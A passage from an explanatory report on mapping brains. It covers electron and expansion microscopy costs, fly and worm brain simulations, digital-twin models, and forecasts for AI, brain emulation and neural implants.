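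The images show the shape of every cell and the tiny packets of chemical messenger at each synapse. But they are in shades of grey, so two synapses can look alike even if their receptors, the proteins that respond to the messenger, differ. Gap junctions, through which some neurons pass electrical signals directly to each other, are also hard to find.

Expansion microscopy makes the tissue itself bigger. Researchers soak a slice in chemicals that set into a gel like the absorbent material in nappies. The researchers then loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue's proteins away from each other. After repeated swelling, the slice can be 16 times its original length, width and depth. A structure 20 nanometres across then measures 320 nanometres, which a light microscope can resolve. In 2025 a team using a version called LICONN traced neurons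 in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects.

Light microscopes can also show colour, so researchers can mark particular proteins with glowing dyes. The LICONN team used these dyes to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions. Another team labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining and photographing it repeatedly. However, the dyes reveal only the proteins researchers choose to look for, and uneven swelling can distort the tissue.

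Both methods destroy the brain. The preserving chemicals stop all cell activity, electron microscopy requires cutting the tissue into extremely thin sections, and expansion breaks down the structure that holds the tissue together. Methods that work on living brains are far too coarse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish individual neurons only in the outer millimetre or so. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain, but even its finest images blur thousands of synapses together.

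X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, but a dose high enough to show synapses would seriously damage it. An Asia-Pacific collaboration plans to X-ray a dead human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, at which a single machine would need a little over two years to scan the brain. The scan would show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses.

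### The largest maps so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, combined images from several roundworms. Researchers have since mapped about ten more connectomes. In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The map drew on 21 million images from Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

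The map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, is the largest finished map by number of neurons. Another team recently released a map of a female's brain and nerve cord, so researchers can start to compare individuals. The next complete map will probably be of a larval zebrafish's brain, which has only about 100,000 neurons but would be the first from an animal with a backbone. Januszewski and Jain say the fully checked version is still to come.

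Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest finished piece is one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Allen Institute researchers cut it into more than 25,000 layers, according to Lab Manager. The map contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that the project took over 150 scientists more than seven years. By January 2025, people had fully checked fewer than 2% of the neurons in the map.

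A US government programme called BRAIN CONNECTS is funding the next step. It began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects. Schons says it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. One of its largest projects, led by Harvard, seems to have lost government funding in early 2025, although the work has continued. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told CNN that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible, but that he hoped it would be in three or four years.

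The largest human sample, taken from a patient during epilepsy surgery, is also about one cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 cells, and experts had checked 104 of them when the team released the data. A whole human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume.

### Microscope time

A scope-year is one microscope running for one year. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a cubic millimetre contains a thousand trillion voxels, and a mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. An advanced electron microscope can average 200 million voxels a second, so the scan would take

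500 × 10¹⁵ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels a second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.

Twenty such microscopes could therefore scan a mouse brain in four years, or 80 scope-years. This is a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues, though a rough estimate from 2026 describes it as if it had already happened. The estimate multiplies the 80 scope-years by 2,400, because a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, and gets roughly 190,000 scope-years.

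The multiplication is correct, but the speed is optimistic. A 91-beam microscope can scan up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but stoppages and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. The calculation uses the top of the range. Zanichelli and colleagues also give a more cautious figure. One current project is using two microscopes for five years to scan up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, and they think scanning the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 microscopes. That comes to 200 to 250 microscope-years for a mouse and about half a million or more for a human.

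The size ratio between human and mouse brains matters less. Collman put it at about 1,500 rather than 2,400, which would reduce the human total to 120,000 scope-years. The higher ratio fits better with measured volumes of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres for a human brain and about 0.5 cubic centimetres for a mouse brain.

Expansion microscopy is currently slower. The LICONN team took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But the team used a standard microscope that averaged 17 million voxels a second. A newer design, ExA-SPIM, reaches 946 million, about 56 times as many, which would cut the total to about 16,000.

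| Method | Scope-years for a mouse brain | Scope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 200 million voxels a second | 80 | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 100 million voxels a second | 160 | 380,000 |
| Electron microscopy, scaled from a current project | 200–250 | 480,000–600,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, with optics 56 times as fast | 7 | 16,000 |

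The last row describes a system that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM reached its speed on tissue expanded only fourfold, where it could resolve details no smaller than 250 nanometres across and 750 deep. Expanding the tissue 16-fold instead would spread the dye through 64 times as much space, so the microscope might need longer to collect enough light from each voxel. It also might not sustain its top speed for a whole year. If it averaged a quarter of that speed, the scan would take 64,000 scope-years.

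ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. The 2026 estimate of about $4 billion for a human scan comes from this calculation and covers only the microscopes. Under the same estimate, the brain would be divided into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work, enough to keep roughly 900 to 1,500 people busy for a year. Microscopes can distinguish only about five dyes at a time, so labelling 20 proteins would take four rounds of staining and imaging, and four times as much microscope time.

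Electron microscopy would cost far more. An advanced microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. 190,000 scope-years would require 38,000 microscopes running for five years each, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion. The 2026 estimate of around $100 billion is towards the lower end of that range. Zanichelli and colleagues also quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the total to at least $1.7 trillion. A very large facility would presumably pay less per hour, but $100 billion still looks optimistic for this method.

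At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole human brain would also take up about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. The Allen Institute says this makes it impossible to scan a whole human brain with electron microscopes, and it plans to trace long axons at lower resolution instead. BRAIN CONNECTS also aims for a lower-resolution human map, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

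Handling the data from a scan of a whole human brain may be possible. In tests, software has compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. If that worked for a whole brain, the images would take up about 19 exabytes, which the largest computing companies could store. To finish the scan in a year, the microscopes would have to send out about five trillion bits a second after compression, less than detectors at the CERN particle physics laboratory already produce.

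### Checking the map

In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the software's mistakes on each neuron they checked. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to

86 billion × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours,

or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, it would cost about $3 trillion.

Even this may be too low for the cortex. The sample was so small that most axons extended beyond it, and a complete map would have to include their full length. Proofreaders need about 40 hours to correct just the nearby branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex. At that rate, correcting the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would take about 640 billion hours. Most of the brain's other neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which are probably quicker to check.

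No budget could pay for that much manual work, so mapping a human connectome depends on AI doing nearly all of it. Even the 84-fold speed-up that Google's tracing system might allow would leave more than 3.5 billion hours of work. But many specialists expect proofreading to become largely automatic soon, Schons reports. If they are right, microscopes and tissue preparation will account for most of the cost.

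### The falling cost per neuron

In 2025 prices, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, including preparation, imaging and checking. Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will approach $1 by 2030. They compare this trend with budgets of $1 billion for a mouse brain (about $14 per neuron) and $100 billion for a human brain (about $1.16 per neuron). If the cost reached $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, which is within that budget and about a fifth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.

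Costs halved about every five years between 1986 and 2024. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, they would have to halve roughly every eleven months.

The trend also compares very different animals. Compared with a fly, a mouse has about 25 times as much brain volume per neuron, and a human has about 50 times as much. More tissue requires more imaging, and longer axons lead to more mistakes to correct. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. At that price, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion, or 70 times the budget. So even if mapping a fish brain cost $1 per neuron, a human connectome could still be unaffordable.

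Estimates for the mouse have nevertheless dropped sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading to cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project to take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

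Assuming today's equipment prices, he multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Later ones would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. Most of the difference between his $100 billion and the more optimistic $4 billion depends on whether someone can build a much faster microscope for expanded tissue, and on how much the other steps would cost.

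### What more money could speed up

Microscopes can work on separate pieces of brain at the same time, so buying more of them can shorten the scan almost in proportion. On the optimistic figures, 16,000 microscopes would finish in a year and 64,000 in three months. With more money, the project could also hire more technicians, buy more storage and pay for more proofreading. The supply of microscopes might limit the project at first, since manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year.

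Preparing one block takes four or five days, and hiring more people would not shorten this, because most of the time is spent waiting for gels to set and swell and for dyes to soak in. Larger brains are harder to cut cleanly into slabs, and a damaged section can break thousands of axons. At 20 nanometres per section, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 sections. Protein barcodes could help software match the broken ends, but almost every neuron would need the genes to make them, and the best existing method of delivering such genes through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

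Money also can't replace trial and error on mouse brains, because each attempt would depend on the results of the last. Schons expects AI to speed up some of this work greatly, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen in order.

Scanning a mouse brain would be a cheap way to test the most optimistic estimate for scanning a human brain. If the faster optics worked as hoped, seven microscopes costing less than $2 million in total could image a mouse brain in a year.

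## Whether a brain map can be turned into a working mind

A finished connectome is essentially a huge table. For each pair of neurons, it gives the number of synapses from one to the other, and often whether they excite or inhibit. To run it as a model, researchers must also specify how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strongly each synapse acts, and how both change with experience.

### What the wiring leaves out

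Models of large brains often use a simple equation for each neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron's voltage *v* keeps drifting back to a resting level *v*₀, while signals from other neurons push it up or down:

τ · d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v*) + *I*

*I* is the total input, and τ sets how quickly its effect fades. When *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *v* drops back. After a short delay, each neuron it connects to receives an input equal to the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by the strength of one synapse.

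Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the connectome gives the number of synapses but not their exact strength, their delay or the neuron's electrical properties. Real neurons are also more complicated than the equation because they have dozens of kinds of ion channel and long branches that process some signals locally. Schons (2025) estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that it usually takes thousands of numbers to specify a digital neuron and its synapses.

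In 2021, Simone Holler and colleagues in Zurich measured the signals between connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. A synapse's strength was roughly proportional to its size. A good scan could therefore provide an approximate strength for each synapse, at least for the type they tested.

Guesses about what a brain map leaves out could be badly wrong even if the model behaves correctly. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like the animal's, although their synapses and ion channels differed widely. All of them would pass a test of normal behaviour, but they might react differently to a drug or a change in temperature.

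### From milliseconds to weeks

Researchers understand the fastest changes best. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike, which lasts about a millisecond, and modellers still use them. At this scale, researchers still lack details about particular neurons, because nobody can yet read the number and position of every ion channel from a scan.

A synapse in heavy use may weaken over a few seconds as it runs out of packets of chemical messenger, or strengthen as calcium builds up inside it. Equations from the 1990s describe both effects with a few numbers that differ between types of synapse.

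Longer-lasting changes in a synapse depend on the activity of the two neurons it connects. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of rat neurons in a dish fire repeatedly. The synapse grew stronger if the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired just after. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found a different rule in the mouse hippocampus, where a single large electrical event in a neuron could strengthen synapses that were active several seconds before or after it. An emulation would need to apply the correct rule at each synapse.

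In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that brief bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses in rabbits for hours. For such changes to last much longer, the cell usually has to make new proteins. Over days, neurons also adjust all their synapses together. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cortical neurons in a dish for two days, and the neurons strengthened all their excitatory synapses.

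The wiring itself changes over weeks. In 2015 Alessio Attardo, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues estimated that the small spines carrying most excitatory synapses in part of the mouse hippocampus last one to two weeks on average. Researchers can watch spines appear and vanish but have no rule that predicts which ones will. Hormones and chemicals such as dopamine make changes harder to predict at every timescale, because they alter how readily synapses change.

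Schons counts the full growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for a faithful emulation, and considers no existing brain model fully accurate.

The best-understood update rule for a whole memory system is probably the fly's. When a smell comes with a punishment or reward, dopamine weakens particular synapses in a region called the mushroom body, which changes whether the fly approaches that smell next time. Yoshinori Aso and Gerald Rubin showed in 2016 that different dopamine neurons follow different versions of the rule, with some memories forming faster and others lasting longer. Their work required genetic tools for switching on individual types of neuron, which nobody has for most of the human brain.

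### Why a scan does not reveal the rules

To work out the rule by which a synapse changes, researchers need to see the same synapse before and after a change and know what the two neurons it connects did in between. The methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each synapse only once. With microscopes that work on living brains, they can image the same dendritic spine repeatedly over weeks, but they see only a small region and miss most of the fine structure.

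To see how learning changes the brain, researchers could compare scans of one animal that has learned a task and another that has not. But the two brains would have differed anyway, so it would be hard to tell which differences came from learning. The comparison might work best in flies, whose brains are wired very similarly from one individual to the next. In mammals, experience shapes much more of the wiring.

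The most useful data come from recording a living brain and then scanning the same brain. Schons describes a project by Harvard, Janelia and Google that did this with a larval zebrafish. After hundreds of attempts, the team recorded about 70,000 neurons while the fish responded to various tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. This links each neuron's activity to its wiring. But the scan shows the wiring at only one moment, so the team would have to infer any changes in it from the earlier activity.

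### Four decades with the worm's wiring

The standard objection to brain emulation is that researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still haven't built a convincing digital worm.

The most complete attempt is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They built detailed models of 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, giving each its real branching shape. They connected the neurons according to the connectome and adjusted the strengths of the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in recordings from real worms. The simulated brain controlled a simulated soft body in fluid, and the body's movements changed what the brain sensed. The model zigzagged towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But it covered less than half the nervous system, and Schons judges its range of behaviour limited and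 often inaccurate.

One problem is that the wiring diagram leaves out some of the worm's signalling. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because some neurons release chemicals that drift to other neurons without a synapse between them.

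The worm's neurons are also surprisingly hard to record. The best recordings cover about half of them, and only while the worm is held still. When it crawls freely, they cover less than a third, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. Schons therefore thinks the failure to emulate a worm is weaker evidence about larger animals than critics suppose. That is reasonable about recording, but drifting chemicals are a problem in larger brains too.

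### What the fly models can do

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried the simplest way to run a connectome. They modeled more than 125,000 fly neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, using the same parameters for every neuron. They set each connection's strength to its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error.

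When researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They then tested the model's predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies, and most of the predictions were correct. A brain map with almost no other data can therefore show which neurons take part in some simple reflexes. But most of the model's neurons stayed inactive during these tests, and the model could not learn.

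Other teams use training to fill in the numbers missing from the map. Machine Learning for Science (2024) describes a model of the fly's visual system in which researchers fixed the wiring and trained the other numbers until the model could detect motion in videos. Its activity resembled measurements from several earlier experiments, even though the researchers had not shown it any recordings of neurons. This approach works if researchers know what a circuit is for, which is fairly clear for motion detection but much less so for most of the human cortex.

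Another model, this one of grooming, picked out ten types of neuron that probably coordinate the movements, according to the Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*. When researchers activated one inhibitory type in real flies, the flies stopped grooming almost immediately, as the model had predicted.

Sebastian Seung, a leader of the FlyWire project, finds results like these encouraging. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, he calls them the start of "an entirely new field" of simulating brains from connectomes.

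### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) relayed the claim made at launch that this was a real copy of a biological brain, not an animation or a product of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

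Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes how the team joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates its response. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and moves the body accordingly.

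| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The connectome |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Inferred from the images by software |
| How neurons respond | One simple equation, the same for every neuron |
| How strongly taste and dust activate sensory neurons | Set by hand |
| How brain activity changes speed and turning | A few of more than 1,000 descending neurons, with their effects set by hand |
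| How the legs move | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| The body | An X-ray scan of a fly, with 87 joints |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The connectome therefore helped determine when the fly turned, groomed and ate. The ability to walk had to come from elsewhere, because the map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, where most of the leg circuits are. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

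Eon did not release its full code with the video. A programmer who was annoyed by this rebuilt part of the demonstration in about three days (*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*), which was possible because so many of its components were already public.

The sharpest reply came in August, when Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They randomly wired 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring could hardly have contained instructions for walking. The trained network had learned to produce walking from whatever signals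 it received.

This shows that realistic movement is very weak evidence that the brain inside a model is right. It does not refute everything about Eon's fly, because Shiu and colleagues had separately tested some of the brain model's predictions on living animals. Eon also set the connection between brain and body by hand, whereas Brunton and colleagues trained theirs. A reviewer of the Brunton paper noted that worm circuits naturally produce rhythms, which a walking fly could use, so the result might mean slightly more than it appears to. Shuffling the brain's connections and seeing whether the behaviour persists would be a useful check on any such model. Another reviewer asked for this test on the sphinx, but the paper did not include it.

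### What the male fly map made possible

The new male fly map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons. Hobbyists soon built demonstrations in which the map appeared to play Doom and Minecraft, and *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists others that involved parallel parking and Bitcoin trading. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one for the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had overtrained on a single song and could not play others.

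Scientific work is moving more slowly but has produced better evidence. One group simulated 4,604 neurons from an earlier map of a male fly's nerve cord and isolated a three-neuron circuit that could generate a walking rhythm by itself. If the result holds up, models could take the basic rhythm from the wiring instead of from a controller trained on videos of flies.

In November 2026, researchers from Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, presented a model that connects the nerve-cord map to a whole virtual body. China Science Daily (2026) reports that they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly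 walked forwards made it turn.

This comparison is better evidence than realistic walking because it covers neural activity as well as leg movement, provided the team did not fit the model to the same recordings. Helen Yang, who helped build one of the connectomes, called the approach very promising and wants to try the model when the team releases it.

### Fitting a model to recorded activity

Other researchers train an artificial network to predict a brain's activity instead of mapping its wiring. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes one such model of the part of the mouse brain that handles vision. The team recorded brain activity from eight mice as they watched action films, for more than 900 minutes in total, and trained a network to predict how each neuron would respond. The network could then predict the responses of tens of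 thousands of neurons to new videos and images. Although it was trained only on activity, it could also predict the anatomical type of many neurons, which the team checked against a map of the same tissue.

A Stanford team wants to do this for the whole human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to record roughly 100 people over five years, for about 140 hours each, or 14,000 hours in total. Private donors are funding the work with an undisclosed sum. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them, first in a powerful MRI scanner and then wearing magnetic sensors. The scanner locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and the sensors time it to within about a millisecond.

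A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, so neither method can follow single cells. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either recording, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. The team could test this against recordings from epilepsy patients who already have electrodes. The approach may not work, because many patterns of firing among 70,000 neurons could produce the same blurred signal.

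The Transmitter reports questions about whether the project is feasible and scientifically valuable. Its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers a published exchange between Mineault and Bing Brunton, who led the work on the sphinx. They discuss whether models that predict brain activity also explain it, and whether the models need a body. For uploading, explanation matters less than whether the model would keep behaving like the person in situations nobody recorded.

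A twin of this kind would not be an emulation, even if its predictions were excellent. Its parts would not correspond to the brain's neurons and synapses, and it could predict a brain's current responses without including the rules by which that brain changes over time. It would also combine data from many people. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the same term for a copy of one person's brain that can still learn and adapt, which is close to an upload. Headlines about digital twins can therefore refer to either.

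### The shortage of data

A lack of computing power never held back simulations of the worm. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. Scientists at Fudan University in China have run a simple model with as many neurons as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. They estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of the real number of synapses, and the result did not reproduce that researcher's mind.

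Better algorithms would help, but the sphinx shows that today's training methods can already make the wrong brain produce a convincing walk. Schons concludes that the main barrier is getting the data needed to set the numbers correctly. His 2025 guide estimates that the largest share of neurons recorded individually is about 80% in larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in the mouse, 1% in the fly and almost none in humans. Many of these recordings last only minutes or are too slow to catch every spike.

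The best optical recordings in mice take about two million measurements a second. Schons would like to sample every neuron 200 times a second, which would require 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a human, more than eight million times the rate of the best mouse recordings.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. One reviewer of the sphinx paper doubted that more biological detail alone would produce working simulations. The reviewer cited Blue Brain, a project begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, which fell short of several of its goals. Schons thinks a neuron's behaviour may depend on hundreds of molecules. If so, today's scans miss most of what modellers need.

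Nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain soon, so builders of a human emulation would probably have to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules in dead tissue. Schons considers this approach speculative and underexplored. Researchers could test it in small animals, first recording and scanning the brains of zebrafish or flies to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity. They would then take new animals, train some to avoid a particular smell or light, and build models from scans of their brains alone.

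To pass, the models would have to show which animals had been trained, and predict their activity much better than models with shuffled wiring. They would also have to learn a new task about as quickly as a living animal, which would test the update rules. If the same method then worked on a piece of mouse cortex with only modest new recordings, that would be good evidence that it scales. If every new species or brain region needed its own complete recordings, the method would probably never work for humans. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for the recordings and scans to build a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons.

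## What forecasters expect, and how past forecasts fared

Nobody can use today's models of fly and fish brains to calculate a date for human brain emulation, so every forecast relies on trends, judgement or both. Forecasters also use similar words for different milestones. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines able to do every occupation, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

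### AI

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined here. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

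Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. From this, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI itself was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then tried several ways of projecting the trend:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027.
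- Extending a graph from Anthropic of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their own, more complicated model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods depend on evidence from one company. The forecasters' model had also failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its fastest version had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%, and the forecasters could not firmly establish why the model failed.

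Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more cautious, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can make itself far better using a fixed stock of computers. Erdil thinks it might make ten years of progress in six months this way, but gives only a 10–20% chance of that happening in the next three years.

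The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, measures progress more directly. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at that rate. The index shows that AI was still improving quickly, but it cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI would get.

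### Emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built the most explicit forecast for emulation. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. Each run of Sandberg's has six steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs. The average is a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, but some runs need less detail and others need individual molecules. The level determines how much computing power is required.
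2. Draw a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computing. The model fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data on computing power per dollar. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough power.
4. Draw a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Add the time it takes, typically about ten years.
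5. From the same starting year, add the time neuroscientists need to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates, since an emulation needs all three.

For example, if one run had hardware ready in 2058, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2051, its emulation would arrive in 2058.

Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

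Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the S-shaped curve makes the cost of computing soon hit a floor. When Sandberg later tried a curve with no floor, the median date for emulation moved later, to 2115, because that curve followed the slower long-term trend in computing and missed the faster progress since 2000. With the floor and a different set of past data, the median was 2059.

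The model's emphasis on hardware is outdated. Schons thinks the main obstacle is getting biological data, and technology companies now spend far more on computers than the billion-dollar limit Sandberg assumed. Both points suggest earlier dates, because the model's runs tended to give later dates when hardware caused the delay. However, the model sets no limit on the scanning budget, and twelve of its thirty years have passed without anyone starting to scan a whole human brain at the required detail. Sandberg described the inputs as guesses and advised treating the results with great skepticism.

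Schons based his dates on technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He expects good emulations of animals such as fruit flies within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times as high, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, which extends the range almost to 2100. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so uploading a particular person would take longer. The Allen Institute gives similar dates, but they aren't independent because it was describing the report that Schons led.

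Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, is a more independent source. By October 2025, 173 people had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their combined estimate was November 2073. Kurzweil is much more optimistic. In 2005 he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading.

### Implants for healthy people

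Most predicted dates for augmentation come from companies selling it. In April 2017 Musk told the blog Wait But Why that people without disabilities could use an implant in about eight to ten years, if regulators cooperated and it worked well in patients. More recently he has said that healthy people could get one by 2030. In June 2025 Neuralink planned to have more than 25,000 electrodes per implant by 2028. To get there from 1,024 in 2024, it would have to double the number about every ten months, whereas the number in human implants has doubled about every six years since 2004.

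Investment analysts are more cautious. Neuralink reportedly told investors in 2025 that it expected $1 billion in yearly revenue by 2031. Morgan Stanley had estimated the year before that the whole industry would not reach that figure until about 2041. These are forecasts of sales, not of when an implant will raise a healthy person's mental abilities. Even a healthy volunteer who received an implant in 2030 might control a cursor with it no better than with a mouse.

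| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends, a model and judgement |
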